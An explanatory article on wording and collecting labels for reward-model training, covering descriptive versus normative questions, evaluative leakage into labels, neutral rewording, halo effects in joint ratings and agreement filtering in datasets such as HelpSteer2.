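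Training on descriptive labels instead of normative ones reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20 to 40% noise to the training labels or throwing away 50 to 95% of the data. For comments, switching a small language model from descriptive to normative labels improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the descriptive labels and using a larger model improved it by only 2.1%. However, results for comments varied a good deal between training runs, and whether the difference between the two kinds of label was significant depended on the statistical test.

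The comparison with noise may understate the problem for a developer with a lot of data, because extra labels average out random noise but not the effect of asking a different question.

However, the test favoured the normative labels because the researchers treated them as the correct answers. They did this because they were interested in systems that reproduce people's judgments. A test on descriptive labels would presumably have favoured the classifiers trained on descriptions. The result is therefore a reason to train a model on the question it will have to answer, but it doesn't show that normative labels are better in general.

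The direction of the effect was the same in all four settings and is better supported than its size, which probably won't carry over to reward models. The labellers were workers in the United States and Canada on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and experts might behave differently. Each code had three features, while a developer's guidelines may run to many pages. The researchers picked photos and comments in which at least one forbidden feature could arguably be present, so unclear cases were probably more common than in ordinary use. The study included no reward model built on a large language model, and the only setting with text had one of the smallest gaps.

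### Keeping descriptions and verdicts apart

A developer who wants descriptive labels should not show labellers the rule the labels will be used to apply. This is an easy mistake to make, because explaining the policy at the start of the instructions seems considerate. The developer also should not collect verdicts with reasons and then reuse the reasons as descriptive labels. A labeller who decides that the flight answer doesn't break the rule will probably not record its moral advice as a reason, and an attribute head trained on such data will learn to miss mild cases.

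If a developer wants judgments, even perfectly accurate descriptions may not add up to the ones people would make. Suppose a reward model has separate heads for unrequested moral advice, insults and false claims, and the developer counts a response as a violation if any head detects one of these. If labellers behave as they did in the experiment, this formula will flag more violations than people judging the responses directly would. Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that normative judgment is holistic and doesn't divide neatly into finding the facts and applying the rule. The developer can still use the descriptive heads, but should fit their weights to a sample of direct judgments instead of fixing the formula in advance.

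A language model can be too strict as well. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) describes a content moderation experiment in which a model's probability that a post was toxic was systematically higher than the share of people who called it toxic. This gap is in the same direction as the one between descriptions and verdicts, but models can flag too much for many other reasons.

Whether the stricter answer is a mistake depends on what the labels are for. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is more correct to establish the facts before applying the rule, or to reach a verdict and then give reasons. They point out that juries usually deliver a verdict without first reporting what they found to be true. A developer who has promised users that a model will never give unrequested medical advice may want to count every instance, including those that labellers would excuse if asked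 for a judgment. The descriptive question is better for that purpose, even though the developer will use the answers to enforce a rule.

Descriptive labels also last longer. A developer who changes the rule can keep them, but has to collect the normative labels again.

### Asking for the labeller's own view

The word "descriptive" has another meaning in research on labelling, which can lead a developer to write the wrong instructions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish a descriptive paradigm, which encourages labellers to apply their own beliefs, from a prescriptive one, which asks them all to apply a single belief set out in guidelines. Their descriptive paradigm describes the labellers, as a survey would, by recording how their opinions of a text are distributed.

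One experiment demonstrated the difference by giving 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people, each group with different instructions for deciding whether a post was hateful.

| Question | Further instructions | Agreement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
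| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' κ (kappa) corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means that labellers agree no more often than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they always agree. Correcting for chance matters here because one of the two labels was much more common than the other, and people who mostly give the same label will often agree by chance. The figures for the group asked about personal feelings imply a chance agreement of about 67%, so κ is (0.739 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674), or 0.20.

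Asking whether a post meets "the criteria" did not improve agreement when labellers had only a short definition. They also disagreed about much the same posts as the people who were asked for their feelings, which suggests that they fell back on their own views. The detailed guidelines did improve agreement. This was one small experiment on one topic, but the difference in κ is very large.

A descriptive label, in the sense used here, needs something close to Röttger's prescriptive paradigm, because labellers all have to mean the same thing by the quality. Balagopalan and colleagues likewise count both of Röttger's paradigms as descriptive, because even under the prescriptive one labellers say whether a text has a feature, not whether it breaks a rule. A developer who reads that descriptive labelling "encourages subjectivity", and so asks labellers whether a response feels preachy to them,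 will collect the approval and disapproval that a descriptive label should leave out.

Agreement between labellers also means something different under each paradigm. When labellers apply one standard, disagreement means that someone has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. When they give their own views, disagreement may be what the developer wants to learn about, and Röttger and colleagues warn that taking a majority vote can discard minority beliefs. They also point out that representing a population's opinions takes dozens or even hundreds of labellers per text, which few datasets have. One dataset that does has labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts.

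However, high agreement doesn't show that the guidelines are right. If the guidelines treat every mention of carbon emissions as moral advice, twenty people who follow them will agree closely on labels that most users would reject. The benefit of the prescriptive paradigm is that the standard is written down, so others can read it and object.

### Putting the question to a language model

A language model that labels responses can also answer a different question from the one the developer meant. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) tested whether models distinguish what is likely to happen from what should happen. They wrote 697 scenarios in which two people, such as candidates for an interview for a technician's job, have identical qualifications and differ only in characteristics such as race, gender, class or age. They asked each model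 who was likely to be picked and, separately, who should be. Another language model recorded whether each answer favoured one person or treated the two equally, and it agreed with a human checker on 98.8% of a sample of 720.

Their measure, Normative–Descriptive Separation, is

separation = share of equal answers to "should" − share of equal answers to "likely"

A model scores close to 1 if it treats the two people equally when deciding but predicts that they will be treated unequally in the world. It scores close to 0 if it gives equal answers about as often to both questions. In the customer-service scenarios, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 gave equal answers to 100% of the "should" questions and 2% of the "likely" questions, for a separation of 0.98. GPT-5.5 gave equal answers to every question of both kinds, for a separation of 0.

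Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average separation across six areas of life, at 0.55, and GPT-5.5 had the lowest, at −0.14. The negative score came mostly from hiring and housing, where the "should" prompt told the model to select one candidate. GPT-5.5 often did so, but treated the candidates equally when answering the "likely" question. Without the instruction to select one, its average was 0.02, so it still hardly distinguished the two questions.

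A labeller like this would be a problem if it reported what ought to be true when asked what is true. But the measure counts every equal prediction as a failure to describe, and some of those predictions may be sensibly cautious, since a documented disparity between groups doesn't determine what will happen to two particular people. The test is also about predicting outcomes, and a model that declines to guess who will get an interview might still report accurately whether a response contains moral advice.

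The effect of wording is more useful to somebody writing criteria. In a smaller test with simplified prompts, Bhargava and colleagues removed the word "likely" from the descriptive question, leaving "in the real world" as the only sign that they wanted a prediction. Separation fell from 0.51 to 0.06 for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and from 0.83 to 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.6. Removing "should" from the normative question barely changed any model's average, because the prompt still described the model as the "sole decision maker". A stray phrase about deciding may therefore be enough to make a model treat a question as normative. A descriptive question needs to be clearly worded as one, and a developer should test the wording on the model that will do the labelling.

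Three different uses of "descriptive" are now in play. For the flight answer, they lead to three different questions.

| Whose usage | A "descriptive" question about the flight answer | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Balagopalan and colleagues | Does the response give moral advice that the user did not request? | A feature of the response |
| Röttger and colleagues | Do you personally feel that the response is preachy? | The labeller's own view |
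| Bhargava and colleagues | Is the user likely to find the response annoying? | A prediction |

### How models and people apply a rule

If the developer wants a verdict, a language model can often give one that resembles people's. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, studied cases in which a rule's text and its purpose disagree. One rule forbids shoes in an apartment, to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes violates the rule's text but not its purpose, and a barefoot visitor with filthy feet does the reverse. The researchers asked 115 people and several models to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that somebody had broken the rule.

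Both text and purpose affected people's answers and every model's. This was true for new stories written after the models' training data ended, so the models can't simply have memorised published answers. In a later experiment with four smaller models, a model's average answers typically had a correlation of about 0.91 with people's, and the correlation stayed high when the researchers reworded the instructions or reversed the scale.

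This is another reason why a verdict may differ from a description. The cocktail answer from the first section urges the reader not to drive home, which is moral advice that nobody requested, so it breaks the wording of the rule "give moral advice only on request". But if the rule exists to spare users from sermons they resent, the warning hardly conflicts with its purpose, and a labeller of either kind may well answer that the rule wasn't broken. A head called "moral advice" that is trained on these verdicts will partly measure whether the advice was welcome.

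People's verdicts also depend on how long they have to think. Nunes and colleagues describe an experiment by Flanagan and colleagues (2023) in which some people had to answer within 4 seconds and others had to wait 15 seconds before answering. The hurried group gave more weight to the rule's purpose and less to its text. Labellers who earn more by working faster may therefore produce different normative labels from those paid to take their time. Language models were also told about the time limits, though the limits had no effect on how long they could actually take. Some models' answers didn't change, some changed as people's did, and others changed in the opposite direction.

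A language model's verdicts also vary less than people's. On the seven-point scale, people's answers to a case had an average standard deviation of 1.16, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus, even after the researchers adjusted the models' randomness to match the human spread as closely as possible. Repeated runs of a model may estimate the average verdict reasonably well, but they will make a contested case look more settled than it is. The study also had no descriptive condition, in which the models would be asked only whether the visitor was wearing shoes, so we don't know whether models become more lenient when they know the rule, as people do.

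### Choosing the question

A developer can settle most cases in this order:

1. Decide from the intended use whether the labels should be descriptive, normative or evaluative.
2. For a descriptive label, ask only about the quality, and leave out the rule and any penalty for breaking it. This is also the better choice when several rules depend on the same quality or when the rule is likely to change.
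3. For a normative label, show the rule and ask directly whether the response breaks it. State the rule's purpose if exceptions should count. Keep the reasons for checking the verdicts, but don't train attribute heads on them.
4. For an evaluative label, ask for the labeller's own view and keep each person's answer.
5. If both descriptions and verdicts are needed, put the questions to separate groups, with some responses in common. On those responses, compare the verdicts with the ones that the rule would produce from the descriptions. A large gap means that the descriptions can't replace the verdicts without some adjustment.
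6. Label the test set with the question that the finished model will have to answer, even if most of the training labels answer another.

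## Wording a criterion so that it describes

A developer who has decided to ask for a description can test the wording by checking whether the labeller who has given up flying and the one who flies every week would label the flight answer the same way. "Is the response preachy?" fails this test, because the first labeller will probably say no and the second yes.

### From "preachy" to questions about content

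A first redraft might be "Does the response lecture the user?" This directs labellers to something the response does, but people mostly use "lecture" for advice they didn't welcome, so the first labeller can still answer no. The wording also misses short remarks, since people would rarely call two sentences a lecture.

The next draft is the question from the earlier sections, "Does the response give moral advice that the user did not request?" A labeller can answer yes without disliking the advice. However, this draft no longer covers a sermon given to a user who asked for moral advice. It also gives the same label to the remark about emissions and the warning not to drive home after cocktails. The word "moral" can still let some approval affect the labels, since labellers who agree with the advice may not see it as moral.

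A third draft breaks the question into parts that a labeller can answer by pointing to words on the page:

1. Does the response call something the user might do right, wrong, responsible or selfish, or use a similar word for it?
2. Does the response tell the user to do or consider something that the request did not mention?
3. Did the user ask for a moral opinion?

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
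| The flight answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| A cocktail recipe that ends "Don't drive home. Book a taxi." | No | Yes | No |
| "Flying that often is wrong", to a user who asked whether it is | Yes | No | Yes |
| Three fares, then "Some travellers, of course, prefer not to think about emissions" | No | No | No |

Both labellers can find the word "responsible" in the flight answer, whatever they think of it. The developer then has to choose how to combine the answers to the questions. A rule that counts a response when the first answer is yes and the third is no includes the flight answer and excludes the cocktail recipe. Because the developer's choice is written as a formula, other people can read and criticise it.

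The three questions miss the remark about "some travellers" in the last row, which many readers would find preachier than the original. A fourth question, such as "Does the response imply criticism of the user?", would catch it, but labellers would have to judge what the sentence implies, and those who feel accused are more likely to see an accusation. The developer has to decide whether such cases are common enough to justify letting some of the labellers' evaluations into the labels. The yes/no questions also don't distinguish one moral sentence from five paragraphs of moralising, so if the amount matters, labellers can count the sentences.

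### Crossing description with evaluation

Dean Peabody kept evaluative words and grouped them so that their praise and criticism cancel out. In 1967 he classified adjectives for people by what they describe and by whether they express approval. *Construct-irrelevant item attributes* illustrates this kind of classification with "generous", "extravagant", "thrifty" and "stingy". The first two describe people who spend a lot, and the other two describe people who spend little. Each pair contains one word of praise and one of criticism.

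The same can be done for the length of a response.

| | Praise | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Short | concise | curt |
| Long | thorough | long-winded |

A labeller rates the response from 0 to 4 on each of the four words. Suppose a critic and an admirer rate the same fairly long response.

| | Concise | Curt | Thorough | Long-winded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Admirer | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

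To get the length, add the two words for long responses and subtract the two for short ones:

length = (thorough + long-winded − concise − curt) / 4

critic: (1 + 4 − 1 − 0) / 4 = 1.0

admirer: (4 + 1 − 1 − 0) / 4 = 1.0

To get the evaluation, add the words of praise and subtract the words of criticism:

evaluation = (thorough + concise − long-winded − curt) / 4

critic: (1 + 1 − 4 − 0) / 4 = −0.5

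admirer: (4 + 1 − 1 − 0) / 4 = 1.0

The two labellers agree about the answer's length but disagree about how good it is. A developer who had asked them only how "long-winded" it was would have received a 4 and a 1 for the same text.

The equation L = q + λe + noise explains why this works. Suppose λ, the weight of the labeller's evaluation, is 0.5 for "thorough" and "concise" but −0.8 for "long-winded" and "curt", since people seem to attach criticism to a word more firmly than praise. In the length formula the evaluation then adds up to

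0.5e − 0.8e − 0.5e + 0.8e = 0

With only "thorough" and "long-winded", −0.3e would remain. Four words are therefore better than two, provided the two words of praise are about equally favourable and the two words of criticism are about equally unfavourable.

The rating scale can make the cancellation incomplete. Nobody can rate a long answer below 0 for "curt", so that rating doesn't reflect a labeller's feelings about the answer. If the critic had given "thorough" a 2, the critic's length score would have been 1.25 against the admirer's 1.0, which is still much closer than 4 and 1. The words also have to describe the same thing, and these four do so only roughly, because an answer can ramble for a page without being thorough.

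Length is a convenient example because a developer can check it by counting words, but for the same reason it doesn't need this method. Four ratings make more sense for a quality nobody can count, such as how assertive a response sounds. A reasonable set would be "confident", "arrogant", "modest" and "timid".

In Peabody's (1968) *Group Judgments in the Philippines*, Filipinos and Chinese people living in the Philippines judged each other's group, as well as Americans and Japanese, on 14 pairs of scales that separated description from evaluation. The two groups tended to disagree in their evaluations of each other but to agree about what each group was like. The critic and the admirer should likewise agree on a description even when their evaluations differ. Agreement doesn't make the descriptions true, because both groups may have repeated the same stereotypes.

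Later work suggests how much evaluation there is to remove. In *Evaluative And Descriptive Aspects In Personality Perception* (1970), Peabody re-examined the evidence and concluded that evaluation and description are about equally important in explaining why ratings of many traits go together. In *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors* (1989), Peabody and Goldberg analysed ratings on 57 scales in seven datasets and found that they could re-express the three largest patterns as one dimension of general evaluation and two of description. A reward model's three attribute heads might likewise capture only two descriptive qualities, with the labellers' general liking spread across all three heads.

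### Neutral questionnaire items

Collecting four ratings for every quality is a lot of work. In *Social desirability in personality inventories*, Bäckström and Björklund (2013) proposed a simpler remedy inspired by Peabody's, which is to rewrite each item so that a high answer and a low answer sound about equally good. They illustrate the problem with two equally extraverted people, Jack Enhancer and Jill Fair. Jill rates herself on the behaviour an item describes. Jack does too, but he rates himself higher when the behaviour sounds popular. On a neutral item, he has no reason to raise his rating, so he gives the same answer as Jill.

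Bäckström and Björklund gave 88 psychology students written instructions and a standard personality questionnaire to see whether beginners could rewrite the items. The students' items were less socially desirable, and the new questionnaire kept its reliability and measured essentially the same five traits. Bäckström and Björklund call the method simple and useful but "no miracle cure".

Bäckström and Björklund (2020), in *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales*, reworded personality items to make them more neutral. They changed "Like order" to "Am only pleased if things are put in systematic order", which adds a slight drawback to a virtue, and "Avoid contact with others" to "Feel at ease even with being alone", which makes a fault sound harmless. Fifty students rated how desirable the original and reworded items were, from 1 (undesirable) through 5 (neutral) to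 9 (desirable). With negative items reversed, the originals averaged 6.55 and the reworded items 5.67, less than half as far from the midpoint.

The researchers also measured how much evaluative wording raised each person's scores, by subtracting their scores on the neutral questionnaire from those on the original. The more desirable an original item sounded, the more closely answers to it followed this measure (a correlation of 0.72 across items). For the neutral items, the correlation was 0.09. The measure came from the same two questionnaires, so this isn't an independent test. But in a further study, the neutral questionnaire also gave little support for the broad factors that seem to link all five traits in ordinary questionnaires. Neutral wording might therefore help a developer whose attribute heads all rise and fall together.

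Rewording a criterion to make it neutral can also change what it is about. Somebody who likes order but can live with a mess would agree with "Like order" but not with its replacement. Similarly, somebody may feel at ease alone and still seek company, so a question about one may not measure the other. A developer should check that a neutral criterion still picks out the responses that matter.

These questionnaires are also self-descriptions, and a labeller describing a chatbot's answer has no reputation to protect. Leising and colleagues' results suggest that loaded wording also matters when people judge others, though nobody in these studies rated text.

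The desirability ratings are the easiest part to borrow. Each item received about 29, so before collecting any labels, a developer could ask thirty people how good or bad it would be for a response to fit each criterion, then review any criterion rated far from the middle. Some criteria will have extreme ratings for a good reason. "States a fare that differs from the fare table" will sound bad in any wording, but labellers with the table in front of them will still agree on whether it applies. "Long-winded" will also sound bad, and the developer should try rewording it.

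### Separate questions for broad qualities

Builders of reward models have also often split broad questions into narrower ones, mainly to make the judgments more precise. In 2022, DeepMind researchers did this for Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback. They still asked people which response was better, but they also wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to be human, and asked whether Sparrow had broken them, one rule at a time. These labels were normative because people were judging whether Sparrow had broken a rule, but a developer can divide descriptions in the same way.

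*RLBFF* draws its yes/no principles from people's written comments on responses, whereas earlier schemes for safety and mathematics used about ten fixed principles. Wang and colleagues started with 40,821 pairs of responses and up to three people's comments on each response. DeepSeek V3 had to quote the words that supported each principle, and the researchers discarded the principle if the quotation didn't match the comment. They also discarded the 13.8% of principles that a response satisfied only partly, because "partly" could mean 10% or 90%. Similarly, they preferred yes/no answers to a five-point scale because people will disagree about where "concise" ends and "very concise" begins.

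The last and strictest filter kept a principle only if every other commenter on the response had raised something close to it in meaning. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after allowing for repeats among the three commenters. The remaining principles had 1,414 different names. Like averaging, the filter removes one person's peculiar opinion but not an opinion that all three share.

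The reward model trained on these principles scored higher than the Bradley-Terry model on two public tests, with 83.6% against 78.5% on RM-Bench and 76.3% against 68.9% on JudgeBench. The gap was widest on RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the worse response has the more elaborate style, at 80.5% against 64.2%. This suggests that a named principle makes a model less sensitive to formatting. However, a model trained only on yes/no labels for helpfulness scored 72.2% on those pairs, so about half the improvement didn't require separate principles.

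PrincipleBench, the researchers' own test, began as plain questions that annotators answered about faults in a response, such as whether it "contains repetitions" or "contains incorrect information". The researchers turned these into principles such as "avoidance of repetition" and "accuracy of facts". The model given the principles gained most on repetition, a fault that a labeller can point to. On that principle it chose correctly every time, while the Bradley-Terry model did so 89.7% of the time.

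One result suggests that a principle's name doesn't always control what the model judges. On JudgeBench's reasoning problems, the model picked the correct answer 74.5% of the time when given the principle "ethical compliance" and 69.4% of the time when given "accuracy of information". The difference may be chance, but judging ethical compliance shouldn't help it tell sound reasoning from faulty reasoning. The model was probably responding in part to general merit, whichever principle it received.

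That is more of a concern for a developer who wants to measure one quality, and may not matter to one who wants better answers overall. Wang and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-32B using a slower version of the reward model, which reasons before it answers. Qwen3-32B's score on Arena Hard v2, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training against the Bradley-Terry model.

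### Names that override definitions

More than half of the *RLBFF* principles are single words, such as "clarity", without a definition. A developer could add definitions, but a model may ignore them. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) studies small models that return a probability for each option the user supplies instead of generating text. Each option has a short name and a written definition. Companies use such models to route support tickets and moderate content, and a developer could use one to label responses.

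The researchers changed the names and definitions separately. In one set of tasks, such as deciding whether a film review was positive, the names were good guides to the answer. For the other set, they invented support tickets and a rule for handling them, such as escalating a ticket when a customer on the Enterprise plan asks for a refund. The options were called "escalate" and "hold", and only the definitions contained the rule. The table gives the accuracy of one open model, LAYA-TD.

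| What the model received | Ordinary tasks | Support tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful names and definitions | 84.9% | 74.2% |
| Meaningful names only | 85.6% | 56.9% |
| The names A and B, with definitions | 79.7% | 89.3% |
| Names exchanged between options, with definitions | 13.6% | 83.6% |

On the ordinary tasks, the definitions added nothing as long as the names made sense, and when names and definitions conflicted, the model nearly always followed the names. On the tickets, replacing the names with A and B raised accuracy by 15 percentage points, while telling the model to ignore the names raised it by only 1.4 points.

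Azizi and colleagues traced the effect to how the software writes the options into the model's input. LAYA-TD receives each name followed by its definition. Another model, VON, receives only the definitions and gave identical answers under every set of names. Removing the names from LAYA-TD's input raised its accuracy on the tickets to 89.1%. Adding misleading names to VON's input lowered its accuracy on the ordinary tasks from 85.1% to 22.8%.

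Ordinary language models can behave similarly when they score a fixed set of options. When A and B replaced meaningful names, accuracy on the tickets rose from 78.9% to 90.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 72.3% to 87.7% for Mistral-7B. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with the letters, but with them it gave almost every ticket the same answer, so little can be learned about names from its result.

A developer might carefully define a criterion as "gives moral advice that the user did not request" and then put the heading "Preachy" above it. These results suggest that a model may judge by the heading instead of the definition. People may do something similar. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, labellers with only a short definition of hate speech seemed to fall back on their own views. It is safer to give the criterion a neutral name, such as "Criterion 7", and put everything that matters in the question.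 To check a model, the developer can ask it the same question under two different names and compare the probabilities.

The models also handled negative questions badly. The researchers put "Is it false that" in front of yes/no questions, which reverses the correct answers. The models' probabilities hardly changed, so LAYA-TD's accuracy fell from 64% to 36%, and VON's from 74% to 26%. The researchers didn't test a "not" in the middle of a question, as in "advice that the user did not request". Even so, a positive question such as "Did the user ask for a moral opinion?" is safer, and the developer can reverse the answer afterwards.

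All the models in the study were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and the tickets came from templates. None of the names was a word like "preachy". A larger model may follow definitions more closely, but the two-question check takes little enough effort to be worth running anyway.

### How well people and models recognise evaluation

A developer might ask a colleague or a language model to mark any criteria that contain an evaluation. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how reliable this would be. In the study, 24 linguistics students with a semester of training decided whether each sentence in 22 TED talks expressed an evaluation or was purely factual, with two students reading each talk. An experienced linguist labelled 440 of the sentences, and three language models then labelled sentences from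 the talks.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like Fleiss' κ. The students' agreement with one another averaged only 0.38. The models' agreement with the linguist was between 0.30 and 0.35, about the same as the agreement among the students and the linguist together (0.30). The best of the three, a Qwen model, gave the linguist's answer for 68% of sentences, and further training on some of the linguist's labels raised this to about 70%.

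Some disagreements were probably lapses, as when one student marked "And I remember we got really badly lost" as factual. Others are harder to call mistakes. For example, the linguist and one student heard approval in "We have knowledge", while another student took it as a statement of fact.

These figures probably understate what careful readers can do. The students were not native speakers of English and did not discuss their disagreements to settle them. The guidelines didn't specify whether implied evaluations counted, and one linguist's opinion was the standard of correctness. A criterion is also shorter than a speech, and a developer can discuss it with several people. But the results are a good reason not to treat a wording as neutral just because one reader or one model found nothing wrong with it. When the Llama and Mistral models called a sentence evaluative, they were right about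 90% of the time, but they missed many evaluative sentences. A model's objection to a criterion is therefore much stronger evidence than its approval. Desirability ratings from thirty people are a better check, because the raters don't need to know what counts as evaluation.

### Qualities without a neutral wording

All of this may work for length and moral words but fail for a quality like tact. Suppose a user asks for comments on a weak job application. A tactful response might start with a compliment, or state the problem plainly because the user has an hour before the deadline. The question "Does the response soften its criticism?" is descriptive, but it covers evasive responses as well as tactful ones. Peabody's method also groups "tactful" with "evasive", and puts "frank" and "blunt" on the other side, so the formula measures how much the response softens its message. Tact means softening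 the message by the right amount for the user, and someone has to judge what that amount is.

"Helpful" is harder still, because English has no common disapproving word for the same quality. Without one, a developer can't make a set of four.

Peabody's own work gives this objection some support. According to *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* (1984), his 1967 study left out the adjectives whose description and evaluation he couldn't separate. These included words about achievement and affiliation (how people relate to others), and much of what developers want from a response falls under these two headings. Neutral rewriting also has limits, since students still rated items about anxiety and low mood in Bäckström and Björklund's questionnaires as clearly undesirable after the items were rewritten.

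The best reply is to concede the point and label such qualities openly as evaluations. The developer can ask "How tactful do you find this response?", keep each person's answer, and call the resulting head "judged tact". An evaluation in a descriptive label does harm because the developer mistakes it for a description, and nobody would make that mistake here. Wang and colleagues did part of this when they removed "helpfulness" from their principles.

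The developer can still ask neutral questions about the same responses, such as whether each one names the problem, softens the criticism, or comments on the user's ability. If the answers predict labellers' judgments of tact well, including among labellers with different tastes, the questions can replace those judgments. If they predict them poorly, the developer should keep the judgments and not present a measure of softening as a measure of tact.

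## Collecting labels one criterion at a time

Reading a response takes longer than answering a question about it, so the cheapest way to collect labels is to show each labeller a response once and ask every question about it. A labeller reading the flight answer would say whether it gives unrequested moral advice, whether the fares are right, how assertive it sounds and how good it is overall. But a labeller who has just called an answer poor may let that opinion affect their other answers, even if the questions are worded neutrally. A developer can guard against this by asking each labeller about only one criterion, but then has to pay several people to read the same response.

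### One criterion or several

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, compared the two arrangements on the same texts. They paid workers on Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing site, to write 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles for a job application. Workers on the site then rated each text from 1 to 5 on coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. In some tasks they gave only one of these ratings, and in others they gave all five, in random order. For each criterion, every text received 100 ratings from the single-rating tasks. From the five-rating tasks, each review received 74 ratings per criterion and each profile received 100.

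| | Reviews, separate | Reviews, together | Profiles, separate | Profiles, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.64 | 3.64 | 3.43 | 3.45 |
| Variance between a labeller's ratings of one text on different criteria | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Variance between a labeller's ratings of different texts on one criterion | 0.95 | 0.74 | 1.02 | 0.91 |

Asking for the ratings together hardly changed their average, but it brought each labeller's ratings of the same text closer together. The variance between criteria fell by 37% for reviews and 28% for profiles. Some of this drop came from caution, since labellers gave more 3s and 4s when they had five ratings to give. But caution also brings ratings of different texts closer together, and the variance between texts fell by only 21% for reviews and 11% for profiles, so a halo effect would explain the rest of the drop between criteria.

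Workers gave their separate ratings on different days, so ordinary inconsistency could also explain why those ratings were more spread out. Many people took part in both conditions (137 of the 549 who rated reviews), and the paper contradicts itself about which condition ran first. All five criteria were terms of praise, so the experiment shows less about descriptive questions, where a halo effect may be weaker. Because the joint task included overall quality, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from asking for that overall verdict.

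Workers earned $0.02 for a single rating and $0.05 for all five, so a full set of separate ratings cost twice as much.

Giving each criterion to different people lowers the correlations between criteria, but it may not make the labels any cleaner. In the earlier worked example, where λ was 0.6, labels for two unrelated criteria correlated at 0.22 when one labeller answered both. If two labellers answer one question each and share half the variance in their evaluations, the correlation falls to 0.18 / 1.61, or 0.11. If they share none, it falls to zero. In all three cases, evaluation accounts for 0.36 / 1.61, or 22%, of the variance in each label. That percentage falls only if λ does, and separate questions lower λ only if a labeller looking for one feature pays less attention to how good the response is. Ito and Kashima's variances avoid this problem because they always compare ratings by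 the same person.

### Correcting joint ratings afterwards

A developer who already has joint ratings can try to estimate the halo effect and remove it. Ito and Kashima started from a model that treats the criteria as unconnected:

rating = general quality of the text + its difference on this criterion + labeller's leniency + criterion's leniency + random error

They then gave each labeller an impression of each text:

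impression = general quality of the text + labeller's leniency + random departure

rating = impression + difference on this criterion + criterion's leniency + random error

The random departure enters all five of a labeller's ratings of a text, so if a labeller rates a review unusually high on everything, the model can attribute this to a favourable impression instead of five separate merits. Another change made the random error equally large for every criterion.

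To test the models, the researchers estimated each text's qualities from the joint ratings of five to ten labellers. They compared the rankings with the average of the 100 separate ratings, which they treated as the truth. When ten labellers rated the coherence of reviews, adding the impression term raised the correlation from 0.08 to 0.39, and making both changes raised it to 0.52.

Other results were less impressive. Across five criteria and six group sizes, adding only the impression term improved the correlation in 26 of 30 cases for reviews but in 17 of 30 for profiles. With both changes and ten labellers, the correlation for overall profile quality fell from 0.58 to 0.38. The results also varied erratically with the number of labellers, and the researchers didn't compare their models with a plain average of the joint ratings. The method may make existing joint ratings more useful when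 a developer can't collect the data again, but it is too unreliable to justify collecting new joint ratings.

### What raised agreement in HelpSteer2

Developers usually check labels by seeing whether labellers agree. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe in unusual detail how they raised agreement on the five attributes from the first section. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated pairs of responses on all five attributes, one response at a time. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points.

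Agreement was poor at first, so the team clarified the guidelines, for instance on whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation. They also kept only the three annotations of each response that agreed most closely, and removed annotators who often disagreed with others. Finally, they dropped about 10% of the samples because their helpfulness ratings were still more than two points apart. In total, they left out about half of the annotations.

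The table reports agreement as weighted Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance, as Fleiss' κ does, but counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Attribute | κ at first | κ after the improvements | κ after the last filter | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 | – |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
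| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

These figures can't show how much the clearer guidelines helped, because discarding conflicting annotations raises κ regardless of the guidelines. The κ for coherence is low partly because responses averaged 3.64 out of 4, which left few real differences for annotators to agree about.

The last filter selected responses by agreement on helpfulness. Helpfulness is an evaluation, so the filter favoured responses that annotators liked about equally. In the worked example, two labellers' labels for a criterion correlate at 0.62 if their evaluations are unrelated and at 0.84 if their evaluations are identical. Keeping only the cases where evaluations match can therefore raise agreement substantially without reducing leakage in any single label. It also makes the average of several labels worse, because averaging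 can't remove an evaluation that the labellers share.

Correctness and helpfulness correlated at 0.94, which is suspiciously high. If κ is roughly the reliability of one rating, then the average of three ratings has a reliability of

3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92

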